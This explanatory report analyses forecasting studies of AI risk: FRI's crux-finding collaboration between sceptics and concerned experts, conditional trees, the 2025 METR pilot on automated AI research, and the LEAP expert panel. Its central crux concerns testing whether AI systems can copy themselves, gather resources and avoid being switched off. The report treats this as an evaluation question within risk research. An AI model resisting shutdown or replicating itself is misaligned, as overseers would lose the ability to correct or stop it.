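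0.35 × 8 + 0.65 × 4.3 ≈ 5.6 percentage points.

FRI uses a logarithmic version of this, because going from 0.1% to 0.2% is often a bigger change of mind than going from 15% to 18%. If a forecaster moves from *p* to *q*, the size of the move is

*D*(*q*, *p*) = *q* log(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) log((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)).

This is how much better she now expects *q* to score than *p* under the logarithmic scoring rule, which, like the Brier score, rewards honest forecasts. With logarithms to base 10, Maria's crux has a value of

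0.35 × *D*(0.28, 0.20) + 0.65 × *D*(0.157, 0.20) ≈ 0.0045.

To put that number in context, FRI divides it by the value of the best possible question, which would reveal whether the catastrophe happens. For Maria that maximum is 0.217, so she expects her crux to settle about 2.1% of her uncertainty. This would have been one of the better questions for the concerned group.

A second score, the "value of discrimination", measures how much the answer to a question should narrow the gap between two people's forecasts. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate it with a sceptic they call Blake and a concerned participant they call Yael. The crux in their example is whether METR (then called ARC Evals), which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group will conclude by the end of 2030 that the best systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off.

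| | Blake | Yael | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, forecast now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If testers find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake gives the finding a 15% chance and Yael 31.5%. FRI combines these by taking the geometric mean of their odds, which gives 22.17%. The expected gap is then

0.2217 × 30.3 + 0.7783 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 points,

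about one point less than now. Rosenberg and colleagues put the reduction at 5.35%, or 1.2 points. Their percentage comes from a logarithmic measure of disagreement, and they seem to have applied it to the original 22.7 points, which is why their figure is slightly higher than the plain average.

Blake's forecast would hardly change whatever the testers found, so the answer would not bring Blake and Yael together in the middle. Yael would become less worried if the testers found nothing, but the gap would grow by more than seven points if they found the abilities.

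The expected reduction in the gap is also likely to be small for any crux, because Yael can't expect the answer to push her forecast in a particular direction. If she did, she should change her forecast today. Her forecasts for the two possible answers, weighted by the probability she gives each, average to her current forecast (0.315 × 30.5% + 0.685 × 19.4% = 22.9%). The expected gap shrinks only because Blake thinks the finding is less likely than she does, and the combined probability is midway between theirs. The expected reduction is zero if Yael's 31.5% is right and about 1.8 points if Blake's 15% is right.

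The same logic applies to the sceptics. Someone whose forecast is 0.1% can't consistently believe it has more than a 10% chance of rising above 1%.

### The best cruxes, and how little they closed

Participants and FRI staff came up with about 250 ideas. FRI turned the most promising into 33 questions for quick forecasts of about ten minutes each and four for more careful forecasts of about an hour. It then scored each question for all 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant.

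The question about METR's tests was the best crux for 49 of the 121 pairs, counting two slightly different versions, while the runner-up was best for only seven. Yet it would close only about 5% of the gap for the median pair. It would make no difference for many pairs and would push a few further apart. The concerned participants disagreed about what a positive result would mean. Some thought it would show that dangerous AI was coming sooner, while others were reassured that somebody would be testing well enough to catch it.

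The sceptics' median probability for that result was 1%. If it happened, they would raise their forecast of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. So they were willing to change their minds if someone demonstrated the danger, but they thought this almost certainly wouldn't happen by 2030.

Each group would learn most from seeing its own side change its mind. The most informative question for the sceptics was whether, in 2030, the median XPT superforecaster would put the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would say they had halved their estimates of the risk. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered the second question said the researchers' views wouldn't affect their forecasts. As a result, its answer should leave the groups further apart on average, which made it the most "divergent" of the questions resolving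 by 2030.

This may be less tribal than it sounds. If people whose judgment I trust changed their minds, I would assume they had learned something, and Rosenberg and colleagues think this is the more likely explanation. But because the two sides have different peers, peers' opinions are not much help in settling the argument.

Some features of the study could have made the cruxes look weaker than they are. FRI never asked how people would react if several events happened together, and a run of surprises might move a sceptic much more than any one of them. Participants also made most of their forecasts very quickly. They forecast only the case where each event happened, and FRI used their existing answers to calculate the case where it didn't. With 11 people on each side, the exact ranking of most questions means little.

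### Conditional trees

The participants may also have missed the best questions. In a separate project, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (*Conditional Trees*, 2024) interviewed 21 AI and existential risk experts and three superforecasters to look for better ones.

A conditional tree is a diagram of events, each of which makes a final outcome more or less likely. The interviewer first asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The interviewee then named an event, typically by 2030, that had at least a 10% chance and would change that probability a lot. Assuming that event had happened, the interviewee gave a new probability of extinction and looked for a further sign of danger by a later date such as 2050, and then another by 2070. Interviews took about an hour, and FRI promised $1,000 to anyone whose interview produced one of the most valuable questions.

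McCaslin and colleagues turned the interview results into 75 forecasting questions and had them rated by seven superforecasters and one forecaster with a comparable record but not the official title. They compared 13 of these questions with the ten AI questions that had attracted the most forecasters on two public platforms. Nine of the 13 were more informative than all ten platform questions. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times more informative.

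That result is less impressive than it sounds, because public platforms don't choose questions for what they reveal about extinction. Their best question scored only 0.28% of the maximum. The best question from the interviews, about AI causing large-scale deaths and the response being ineffectual, scored 6.34%, still a small fraction. The eight raters also spent no more than a minute on each conditional forecast.

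But the method seems to produce different questions. About 48% of the topics on the platforms were about acceleration, compared with 36% of the interview questions, which focused more on alignment and harm. People already ask a lot about how fast AI is moving, but perhaps too little about the consequences. Still, one of the highest-rated questions was about revenue from deep learning, the technique behind modern AI systems. Revenue is much closer to a measure of speed than of danger.

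Both projects compare which events matter to whom. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes another approach, in which one person fills in their own probabilities for another person's whole chain of events. That could show which step the two disagree about, not just that they reach different conclusions.

### Disagreement about speed and disagreement about harm

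Most of this evidence is about catastrophe, and someone can expect very rapid AI progress without expecting it to cause one. But several of the candidate cruxes were about speed. The table below gives the median answers in the adversarial collaboration. The last two columns are forecasts of existential catastrophe by 2100, assuming the crux event happens.

| Event (by 2030 unless stated) | Chance: concerned | Chance: sceptics | Catastrophe if so: concerned | Catastrophe if so: sceptics |
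|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI passes a coding milestone | 65% | 70% | 25% | 0.12% |
| AI solves novel maths problems | 10% | 20% | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI creates and deploys new AI software by itself | 10% | 2% | 30% | 0.21% |
| Computing power needed for a leading result falls 100-fold within a month | 15% | 2% | 32% | 0.30% |
| US growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | 25% | 10% | 25% | 0.10% |
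| World output grows over 15% in a year, by 2070 | 43% | 2% | 26% | 0.50% |

The sceptics didn't generally expect weak AI. Their probability was slightly higher than the concerned group's on coding and twice as high on mathematics. Both groups also expected "powerful AI" by 2100, meaning AI that outperforms people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields of thought. The median probability was 90% among the sceptics and 88% in the concerned group.

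The two groups disagreed about whether such abilities would in turn speed up AI progress. A 100-fold efficiency gain in one month would be hard to achieve unless AI had found ways to improve itself, and participants tended to interpret it that way. The concerned group thought such a gain was over seven times more likely than the sceptics did.

The two groups' forecasts on world growth didn't overlap. Concerned participants' forecasts ranged from 15% to 75%, and sceptics' from 0.1% to 11.2%. FRI had chosen these people for their views on catastrophe, not growth, so the separation suggests that views on the two tend to go together.

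The two groups still disagree, as the last two columns show. If everyone agreed that the world economy would have a year of 15% growth by 2070, the sceptics would give catastrophe a 0.5% chance and the concerned group would give it 26%. In odds, that is a gap of about 70 to 1, compared with the original 330 to 1, but most of the disagreement remains on a logarithmic scale. Ten participants said such growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight said less likely, and four saw no difference. Those who found it reassuring reasoned that an economy can't grow that fast unless people have learned to control very capable AI.

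A 4% average growth rate in the US had no value of information for the median person in either group. Many participants saw no clear link to AI risk, or thought such growth too similar to past booms to be surprising. FRI scored every crux by how informative it was about catastrophe, so a question with a low score could still be very informative about how quickly AI is changing the economy.

The longer-run forecasts also suggest that much of the disagreement is about timing. FRI asked about a wide set of bad outcomes from AI, including extinction, the loss of half the population and a severe fall in human well-being. Over the next thousand years, the concerned group's median probability was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%. The concerned group's median was 35% for the period before 2100 and 1% for 2200 onwards, while the sceptics' was 7.6% and 20%. The median year in which participants expected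 AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics, three of whom answered "never".

Those sceptics expected AI to outperform people at nearly all mental work within the century, but expected the consequences to take another few hundred years. This was partly because they doubted that companies and governments would adopt AI quickly. They gave a 20.4% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 without being in wide use, compared with 4% for the concerned group. They also thought that robots would lag and that some important tasks would still need people. For these forecasters, an earlier date for powerful AI wouldn't by itself imply faster economic growth.

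The before-and-after forecasts here are about catastrophe, so they don't show whether discussion can narrow disagreement about speed. Disagreement about speed should be easier to narrow, because a test of whether AI can do a researcher's work may produce a result within a year or two, and both sides can agree beforehand on what would count as passing. In FRI's 2025 pilot study with METR, a hypothetical test result narrowed a gap between forecasters.

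## The 2025 pilot study on automated AI research and a threefold acceleration

In 2025, METR and FRI surveyed eight domain experts and ten superforecasters about whether AI systems would speed up AI research, and what would happen if they did. METR wanted to know what high scores on its tests of AI research ability would imply, so participants forecast the chance of a rapid acceleration, then forecast it again assuming AI had reached various levels of research ability. METR published the results in *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* in August 2025.

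The two groups disagreed moderately about whether the acceleration would happen, and assuming one hypothetical test result almost eliminated that disagreement. They disagreed far more about the consequences, and no assumption METR and FRI tried brought the groups together on those.

### What counts as a threefold acceleration

The main question was whether, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024.

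If effective compute grew tenfold a year from 2018 to 2024, it grew 10⁶-fold, or a millionfold, over those six years. To grow a millionfold in two years, it would have to grow a thousandfold (10³) each year, equal to three years of growth at the old rate. More generally, if the old yearly growth factor is *g*, fitting six years of growth into two requires a new yearly factor *h* such that *h*² = *g*⁶, so *h* = *g*³.

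This requires much faster growth than tripling the yearly factor would produce. If growth rose from tenfold to thirtyfold a year, effective compute would grow 900-fold in two years, less than a thousandth of what is required.

Tenfold annual growth is at the low end of recent estimates. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the computing power used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, while algorithms have become two to six times more efficient each year. Together, these give growth of 10 to 30 times a year. Over six years, tenfold annual growth comes to a factor of one million, and thirtyfold to 729 million. The estimates don't exactly match the years 2018 to 2024, but they show that the baseline is uncertain by a factor of several hundred.

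Both groups thought a sharp acceleration in physical computing power was unlikely. They considered post-training the most likely component to accelerate. This means improvements made to a model after its main training run, such as teaching it to reason step by step. If computing power kept growing only fivefold a year, nearly all of the extra growth would have to come from better methods. In the tenfold example, algorithmic efficiency used to double each year and would now have to improve 200-fold, which is 7.6 times as many doublings per year. Starting from sixfold improvement a year, the same calculation gives 4.8 times. A threefold acceleration overall would therefore require algorithms to improve roughly five to eight times as fast as before.

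The deadline is also tight. A two-year period that ends before 2029 has to begin by the start of 2027, so someone who expects AI to take over AI research in the middle of 2028 could reasonably answer close to zero. On the other hand, a large increase in investment or a human breakthrough would also count, because the question doesn't require AI to be the cause.

The threshold is also relative to the pace of progress in 2018–2024, not the pace when participants answered. METR elsewhere describes it as fitting the three years of progress up to GPT-5's release in August 2025 into one year. The two descriptions match only if the pace stayed constant. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* (2026) suggests that progress had already sped up on three of four measures. If so, a further speedup of less than threefold would meet the 2018–2024 threshold.

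### Deciding when two models perform equally well

Measuring the gain from better algorithms means deciding when two models have "the same performance", which is difficult when their abilities are very different.

METR and FRI chose to compare models by economic value rather than by how well they predict text, the measure earlier researchers often used, because post-training can make a model far more useful without making it better at prediction. A panel of experts would judge the models' value using benchmarks and other investigations. The growth in effective compute would then be the extra computing power a team would have needed to match the later model with the algorithms available at the time of the earlier one, given about three months to adapt them to the larger scale.

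To apply this to one model from January 2027 and another from December 2028, the panel would have to estimate whether a team in early 2027 with perhaps a million times its actual computing power could have built something as valuable as the later model. Nobody can run this experiment. The older algorithms might also be unable to produce some ability that customers pay for, no matter how much computing power the team had.

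As with any panel-judged question, forecasters had to predict the panel's judgment as well as the progress of AI, and here the panel was only theoretical. Two people with the same picture of AI in 2028 could give different probabilities if one expected the panel to say "a hundred thousand times" and the other expected "ten million times". METR saw signs in the written rationales that participants had interpreted the concepts differently, despite the work that went into defining them.

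### The forecasts

The table shows the chance that each group gave to a threefold acceleration. Percentages are medians.

| Assumption | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI does better than human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |
| AI scores above human level on RE-Bench | Little change | Little change |
| A panel of experts agrees that AI can replace human researchers | More likely than not | Divided, with some much more sceptical |

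RE-Bench is METR's benchmark for research engineering in machine learning. In each task, a person or AI system gets working code and a goal, such as making a training program run faster without changing its results. A score of 0 means no improvement on the starting code, and 1 means matching the task designers' solution. The pilot's participants considered a score of 1.4, which one of them described as roughly the average of the best human scores. The human scores come from about 70 attempts by skilled engineers, including some from leading AI companies. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* estimates that the highest average score anyone could reach within a week is about 1.5 to 1.8.

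In METR's 2024 RE-Bench, AI agents did better than people over two hours and worse over eight. People seem to gain more from extra time, perhaps because they can notice that an approach is failing and think of another. This is a reason to ask about month-long projects, since a system could outperform people on every day-long task and still be a poor researcher.

The participants gave two reasons for giving RE-Bench little weight. Many already expected AI to reach the top of it by 2027, and one called superhuman coding "essentially the baseline scenario". Others doubted that the benchmark measured the right things. One participant, who put the chance of a score of 1.4 at 50% or more, pointed out that the tasks are few and static, so developers would train for the test, even if unintentionally. Another thought that a large speedup in AI research depends on novelty and open-ended planning, which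 RE-Bench doesn't capture well.

Both reasons seem sound. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for RE-Bench in a separate survey was basically right, which suggests that forecasters can predict this benchmark well. And even people who expect very fast progress think AI will need to improve further after reaching a top score. In one of its two models, AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* starts from the saturation of RE-Bench and then estimates how much longer it will take to develop an AI system that can do any coding task at a leading company.

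When forecasters assume that AI beats human researchers at month-long projects, the gap between the experts' and superforecasters' medians shrinks from 12 percentage points to 2.5. In odds, the experts' forecast goes from 2.9 times the superforecasters' to 1.2 times. METR concludes that such a result would resolve most of the disagreement about acceleration. By comparison, the best crux in FRI's 2023 adversarial collaboration would have closed about 5% of the gap on catastrophe for the median pair.

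Almost all of the change in the estimates came from the superforecasters. The *International AI Safety Report* describes forecasters' estimates as rising to 18% in this scenario, but the experts were already at 20% and hardly moved. Both groups ended up at around one in five, so they thought a threefold acceleration would probably not happen by 2029 even if AI could outdo people at a month of research.

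It is odd that the experts' forecast stayed still. If a threefold acceleration is likely to come from automated research, then learning that AI can do research should make it more likely. One explanation is that most of the experts already expected AI to pass such a test. Another is that the median conceals what individuals did. Here is an invented set of eight forecasts:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Median |
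|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assumption | 1% | 5% | 10% | 18% | 22% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 20% |
| AI wins at month-long projects | 4% | 15% | 19% | 19% | 22% | 70% | 85% | 95% | 20.5% |

Seven of these eight people raised their forecasts, several of them by a lot, but the median rose by only half a point.

### What the two numbers imply about the test itself

Suppose a single forecaster gave both of the superforecasters' medians, 8% with no assumption and 18% if AI wins at month-long projects. Her two answers limit what she can believe about the test. Call the probability that AI wins *q*, and the probability of a threefold acceleration if it doesn't win *r*. Then

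0.08 = 0.18*q* + *r*(1 − *q*).

Since *r* can't be negative, 0.18*q* can't be more than 0.08, so *q* is at most 0.08/0.18, or 44%. It can only be that high if she thinks a threefold acceleration is impossible unless AI wins. If she gives it a 3% chance when AI doesn't win, *q* falls to 33%. She must therefore think AI will probably fail to beat human researchers at these projects in the period she has in mind.

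For someone with the experts' medians, the limit is 0.20/0.205, or 98%, which rules out almost nothing. The groups may have differed mainly about whether AI would pass the test and agreed about what would follow if it did, but the medians can't prove this.

The limit applies to one person's beliefs, and two medians can come from two different people. Consider three forecasters, each of whom is perfectly consistent:

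| | Threefold acceleration | AI wins at month-long projects | Acceleration if AI wins | Acceleration if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 6% | 30% | 18% | 0.9% |
| Ben | 8% | 90% | 8.5% | 3.5% |
| Chloe | 30% | 90% | 32% | 12% |
| Median | 8% | 90% | 18% | 3.5% |

The group's medians are 8% (Ben's) and 18% (Anna's), the same as the superforecasters', but its median probability that AI wins is 90%, more than twice the supposed limit.

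If the same people answered both questions consistently, at least one superforecaster gave AI a 44% chance or less of winning. The superforecasters' median forecast rose to 2.25 times its original value, which would have been impossible if they had all put AI's chance above 44%. Each person's forecast of the test result would be needed to determine whether most of them put it at 44% or less.

The same arithmetic shows why RE-Bench could not have changed some people's forecasts much, whatever they thought of the benchmark. Someone who gives the acceleration an 8% chance and a score of 1.4 a 90% chance can't go above 8.9% after seeing that score. For the participant who gave the score a 50% chance or a little more, the limit would be about 16% from the same starting point, so the rest of the reason their forecast moved so little has to be that they expected the score to mean little.

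### If AI could replace researchers, would progress triple?

The experts thought a threefold acceleration would be more likely than not if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, but gave it a 20.5% chance if AI wins at month-long projects. They apparently saw a large difference between doing well on a research project and doing a researcher's job. The *International AI Safety Report* mentions that benchmarks tend to leave out the ambiguous goals researchers have to manage and the long time it can take to find out whether a new algorithm improved a model.

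Some superforecasters were much more sceptical even about full replacement. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) describes serious arguments on their side. Erdil and Barnett argue that automating AI research would probably not accelerate AI progress on its own. Whitfill and Wu argue that computing power and intellectual work are complements in experiments on the most advanced models, meaning that more of one is of limited use without more of the other. In that case, if a laboratory suddenly had a thousand times as many researchers but the same chips, most of the new researchers would be waiting for computing time.

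If AI did its share of the work instantly, research would run three times as fast only if that share had taken up two-thirds of the time, including time spent waiting for experiments. If computing power kept growing at its usual rate, algorithms would have to improve five to eight times as fast to triple overall progress, and AI would need to remove about 80% to 87% of the time. This calculation is simplistic, because AI researchers might also choose better experiments or write code that gets more out of each chip. But it explains how someone could accept that AI will do all of a researcher's thinking and still doubt that progress would triple.

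*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises a different possibility, that more automation may be needed just to maintain the current rate of progress. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, a laboratory could hand over more and more of its research to AI without speeding up progress.

The argument for acceleration is that the gains could build on themselves. METR cites economic models in which many years of progress at the current rate happen within months. Whether that happens depends on how soon the remaining bottlenecks limit progress, so a panel's verdict that AI can replace researchers would not settle the question.

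### What a threefold acceleration would do to the world

METR and FRI also asked about four extreme events, using unprecedented changes in global energy consumption and disasters on the scale of COVID-19 as signs of drastic social change. For every event, the superforecasters' median was below 0.5% and the experts' was above 18%. The experts' odds were therefore at least 44 times the superforecasters', compared with 2.9 times for the acceleration itself.

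The energy events were a doubling or halving of world consumption within one year. A doubling would mean adding as much supply in twelve months as the world had built up until then. A high answer therefore shows that a forecaster expects a great deal from AI, but a low answer may only reflect doubt that power stations, mines and grids can grow that quickly, even if AI transforms the economy.

Participants then forecast these events again, first assuming a threefold acceleration and then a tenfold one. Both groups gave significantly higher probabilities, but they raised them by similar proportions, so the gap between them remained. To illustrate with made-up figures, if both groups tripled their forecasts, a superforecaster who went from 0.3% to 0.9% would still think the event very unlikely, while an expert who went from 20% to 60% would now expect it.

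In their rationales, the experts generally assumed that a threefold acceleration would mean AGI had arrived, and that AGI would massively change global energy use. The superforecasters were split on whether such an acceleration implied AGI. They also doubted that AGI would cause disasters on the scale of COVID-19 or sudden changes in energy use, citing technical and physical barriers and human intervention.

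So the two groups were partly imagining different scenarios when they answered the same conditional question. A condition that said only "AGI exists" would have removed that difference, but their forecasts would probably still have diverged, because the superforecasters' doubts about barriers and human intervention also applied to AGI's effects. Sceptics in the adversarial collaboration had similarly expected very powerful AI this century but thought its consequences would arrive slowly.

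The experts' forecasts are also hard to reconcile. Their median forecasts were 20% for a threefold acceleration and more than 18% for each extreme event. If an event could happen only after such an acceleration, an expert who gave both medians would have to think the acceleration made it at least 90% likely. Otherwise, the expert must think the event could have other causes, or could follow from an acceleration that begins too late to meet the 2029 deadline. The medians may come from different people, but they suggest that many of the experts didn't think the danger depended on this particular threshold.

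### How much eighteen people can show

METR describes the findings as only suggestive. It invited experts with experience in either technical AI research or forecasting AI progress. Of the eight, one had a doctorate in computer science, one had a master's degree in a relevant area, and three more had done machine learning research. All had some experience forecasting AI trends. METR acknowledges that they don't represent AI experts in general.

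The choice of experts could have affected the results a lot. Like the XPT's specialists in AI risk, these experts may have entered their field because they already expected AI to be powerful. A survey of ordinary machine-learning researchers might have produced a median well below 20%, or one closer to the superforecasters' on extreme events. FRI also chose its experts differently for the XPT, so the two studies' results don't reliably show a trend.

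Even a random sample of eight would leave the median very uncertain. The range from the second-lowest answer to the second-highest would have a 93% chance of including the population's median. Participants in the pilot disagreed by several orders of magnitude on several questions, so that range could run from a fraction of 1% to well over 10%. With this much uncertainty, the difference between 20% and 20.5% is meaningless, and one or two different superforecasters might have changed the 18% to 12% or 25%. The gap on extreme events is large enough that it's less likely to be due to chance, but the selection of the experts could still explain part of it.

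Small samples are common in research on this subject. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) mentions two earlier interview studies of automated AI research, with eight and five researchers. Small samples are less of a problem for interviews, because an argument can matter even if only one person makes it. The pilot's rationales are useful for the same reason, and are probably more reliable than its percentages.

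Forecasters also have little evidence to base their answers on, a problem that more participants would not solve. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that the existing evidence, including benchmarks, is insufficient for forecasting how automated AI research will develop. Much of the best data, such as internal records of researchers' productivity, belongs to the AI companies. The pilot's most informative condition would also be expensive to test, since a fair comparison needs skilled people to spend a month on each project.

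METR wanted to build longer tests of this kind and track other measures of acceleration. It also thought the disagreement over consequences deserved a closer look before anyone expanded the pilot into a larger, more representative survey.

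## How the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel works

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which FRI launched in June 2025, surveys hundreds of experts repeatedly and puts the same questions to superforecasters and members of the public. FRI's 2025 pilot with METR, by contrast, surveyed eighteen people once. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and reports the results of the first three waves, in which 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public took part.

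With this many people, one or two unusual answers can't move the median much. But a large panel can still be unrepresentative, and its members can misunderstand a question. Both problems affect LEAP, and misunderstanding led to a dispute over one of its most quoted results.

### Who takes part

FRI wanted the experts whom policymakers would be most likely to consult, so it listed candidates in four fields and invited them. The last column below shows the share of people on each list who completed at least one survey.

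| Field | Experts on the panel | Where FRI looked | Share who took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 76 | Most-cited AI researchers, lead authors of top-rated conference papers | 8% |
| AI industry | 76 | Contributors to leading language models, technical staff at well-funded AI companies | 3% |
| Economics | 68 | Most-cited authors on technology and growth, a standing panel of US economists, conference speakers | 9% |
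| AI policy | 119 | Research staff at think tanks | 11% |

Overall, about 7% of the roughly 4,000 people on the lists took part. The shares classify people by the field in which FRI found them, while the panel counts classify them by their current job. FRI also invited 172 people other invitees had recommended. To avoid filling the panel with like-minded friends, it asked each invitee to name two people they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with.

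The industry category is broad. Only 20 of its 76 experts work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. FRI's list also included companies such as Waymo, which runs self-driving taxis and doesn't build leading language models.

Of the 67 superforecasters FRI invited, 60 took part, compared with about one in fourteen of the invited experts. Most of the panel's members of the public had already taken part in demanding FRI studies, so they are unusually willing to spend half an hour on a survey about AI.

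### Correcting for who replied

Few people replied, and Murphy and colleagues found that those who did differed from FRI's original list in two clear ways, either of which could plausibly distort the forecasts. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement concerned with doing the most good and in which many people worry about AI risk, made up 14% of the list but 28% of the experts who replied. Employees of the top AI laboratories made up 18% of the list but only 8% of those who replied.

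FRI corrects for this with raking, a standard method in opinion polling. To bring the first group down from 28% to 14%, FRI would count each member of that group as half a person and everyone else as about 1.2 people. It does the same for age, gender, education, continent, experience and employment at a top laboratory, and gives the four fields equal weight. Each correction slightly changes the other shares, so FRI repeats the corrections until all the shares are close to their targets. In Wave 1, raking brought the effective altruists to 12% and the laboratory employees to 16%.

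These corrections hardly changed the results. The typical forecast stayed the same, and the largest change in any expert forecast was 0.38 standard deviations. That is good evidence that the measured differences don't account for LEAP's findings. But raking can't correct for differences that FRI didn't measure. If the laboratory employees who replied are unusual among their colleagues, doubling their weight makes the problem worse.

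### Pay, pace and dropout

FRI pays experts about $167 per survey, superforecasters $83 and members of the public $8. The median expert spends 44 minutes on a survey, the median superforecaster 90 minutes and the median member of the public 29 minutes. That works out to about $227 an hour for experts and $56 for superforecasters. The real times are probably longer, because the timer stops when someone leaves the survey page to look something up. When experts and superforecasters disagree, the cause could be a difference in effort as well as in knowledge or judgment.

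Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $1,071,000 over two years to support the panel, and Craig Falls, an individual donor, also gave money. The basic payments alone cost about $59,000 for a wave with as many participants as Wave 2.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) plans to continue the panel for at least three years. It originally intended to run a survey about once a month, but the pace has been slower. Wave 2 began in August 2025, and Wave 4 ran between 20 November and 20 December, according to FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. FRI published the results of Wave 8 in June 2026, so it completed eight waves in about a year.

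Murphy and colleagues report that the number of experts completing a survey fell by 23% between Waves 1 and 2 and by 4% between Waves 2 and 3, but these figures seem to cover all participants. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) counts 277 experts, so a 23% fall would require about 360 in Wave 1, more than the 339 who took part in at least one of the first three waves. The number of experts can't have fallen by more than about 18% between Waves 1 and 2. Murphy and colleagues also break down the second fall by field, which implies that 263 experts completed Wave 3, a fall of 5%. The fall was largest among policy researchers, at 7%, and smallest among economists, at under 2%.

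### How forecasters answer a question

Each wave has five or six questions on subjects such as AI investment, benchmark scores, use of AI at work and harm from AI. Unlike XPT participants, LEAP participants work alone, answer each question once, and answer all or nearly all of the questions in a wave. Comparisons between people are much cleaner because everyone has faced the same questions.

Participants give a probability for an event, such as AI helping to solve a famous mathematical problem by 2040. For a quantity, they usually give their 25th, 50th and 75th percentile estimates, but on a few questions they give just one number.

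FRI awards prizes for accuracy under proper scoring rules, such as the Brier score. For a percentile, these rules penalise misses in one direction more than misses in the other. Suppose Maria is choosing her 25th percentile. She loses three points for every unit the outcome falls below it, and one point for every unit the outcome falls above it. If her answer is her true 25th percentile, raising it by one unit gives her a 25% chance of losing three more points and a 75% chance of saving one. These cancel out on average, so she expects to gain nothing by changing her answer.

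To combine the answers, FRI takes the median of all the 25th percentiles, then the median of all the 50th percentiles, and so on. Here is how that would work for three invented experts forecasting the share of work hours in which people use AI:

| | 25th percentile | 50th percentile | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| Tom | 15% | 20% | 25% |
| Priya | 8% | 30% | 60% |
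| Median | 8% | 20% | 25% |

The bottom row combines Priya's low value with Tom's middle and high values. It looks like one person's forecast, but nobody gave it. When Murphy and colleagues write that "the median expert" gives something a 25% chance, they mean a number from a row like this.

LEAP has a real question about work hours, which asks what share generative AI will assist in the US in 2030. The experts' median was 18%, and there are three different ranges around it:

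| Range | How FRI gets it | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| 9%–28% | Median of the 25th percentiles to median of the 75th | How unsure experts tend to be |
| 9%–30% | Middle half of the experts' 50th percentiles | How much experts disagree |
| 7.3%–34.6% | Middle half of all the experts' distributions pooled together | Both at once |

The first two ranges are nearly the same here by coincidence. If every expert were certain but gave a different answer, the first range would shrink to a single number and the second would not.

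Background information may have affected participants' answers to the same question. FRI showed them economists' estimate that generative AI was already assisting 2% of work hours. The economists later revised their paper, and FRI now uses 4.1%. The forecast of 18% is nine times the figure participants saw, but a little over four times the newer one. It isn't clear which increase the experts had in mind. If they chose a multiple of the baseline, they would have given higher answers had they seen 4.1%. A shared baseline can also push everyone's forecast in the same direction, which makes the median of several hundred people less reliable than it looks.

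### Uncertainty and disagreement

Experts' forecasts can be spread out because each expert is unsure, because the experts disagree, or both. LEAP measures the two separately. FRI first pools the forecasts, which amounts to picking an expert at random and then drawing an outcome from that expert's distribution. It then splits the variance of the pool (the average squared distance from its mean) using a standard result in statistics:

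total variance = average of each person's own variance + variance of people's means.

Suppose Maria thinks AI is equally likely to assist 10% or 30% of work hours, and Tom thinks 30% and 50% are equally likely. Maria's mean is 20 and Tom's is 40. Each person's two possible outcomes are 10 points from their mean, so each has a variance of 10² = 100. Their means are also each 10 points from the overall mean of 30, so the variance between them is another 100. The total is 200, half from uncertainty and half from disagreement. Calculating the variance of the four pooled outcomes (10, 30, 30 and 50) directly also gives 200.

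The LEAP experts' results are very close to this example. Across all the questions that let people express uncertainty, 49% of the variance came from individuals' uncertainty and 51% from disagreement between them. If the experts all had the same average forecast, about half of the variance would remain. Among members of the public, individual uncertainty accounted for only 37%.

The balance between experts' uncertainty and their disagreement with each other also depends on how far ahead they forecast. For work hours, uncertainty accounted for 65% of the variance in forecasts for 2025 but only 53% for 2030. Both were greater for later years, but disagreement grew faster.

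The exact split depends on the shape FRI assumes for each person's distribution, because three percentiles don't determine the shape and variance is very sensitive to the extremes. Someone whose percentiles are 10, 20 and 30 has a variance of about 220 if their beliefs follow a bell curve, but about 133 if they consider every value from 0 to 40 equally likely. In a group of such people whose means had a variance of 200, uncertainty would account for 52% of the total variance in the first case and 40% in the second. "About half" is a reasonable summary of LEAP's result, but the difference between 49% and 51% isn't meaningful.

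### What participants write

Participants also explain their forecasts in writing. In the first three waves they wrote 1.7 million words, more than 600,000 of which came from experts and superforecasters. The average expert explanation is 92 words long. Human judges and language models score the explanations, and FRI gives prizes for the best. It keeps the scoring criteria secret so that participants can't write to please the judges.

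FRI analyses the rationales by comparing those for high forecasts with those for low ones and looking for arguments that distinguish the two groups. One question was whether AI would solve, or "substantially assist" in solving, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. Many people with high forecasts cited a claim by the head of Google DeepMind that his company was close to solving one. Many with low forecasts replied that mathematicians had solved only one in 25 years.

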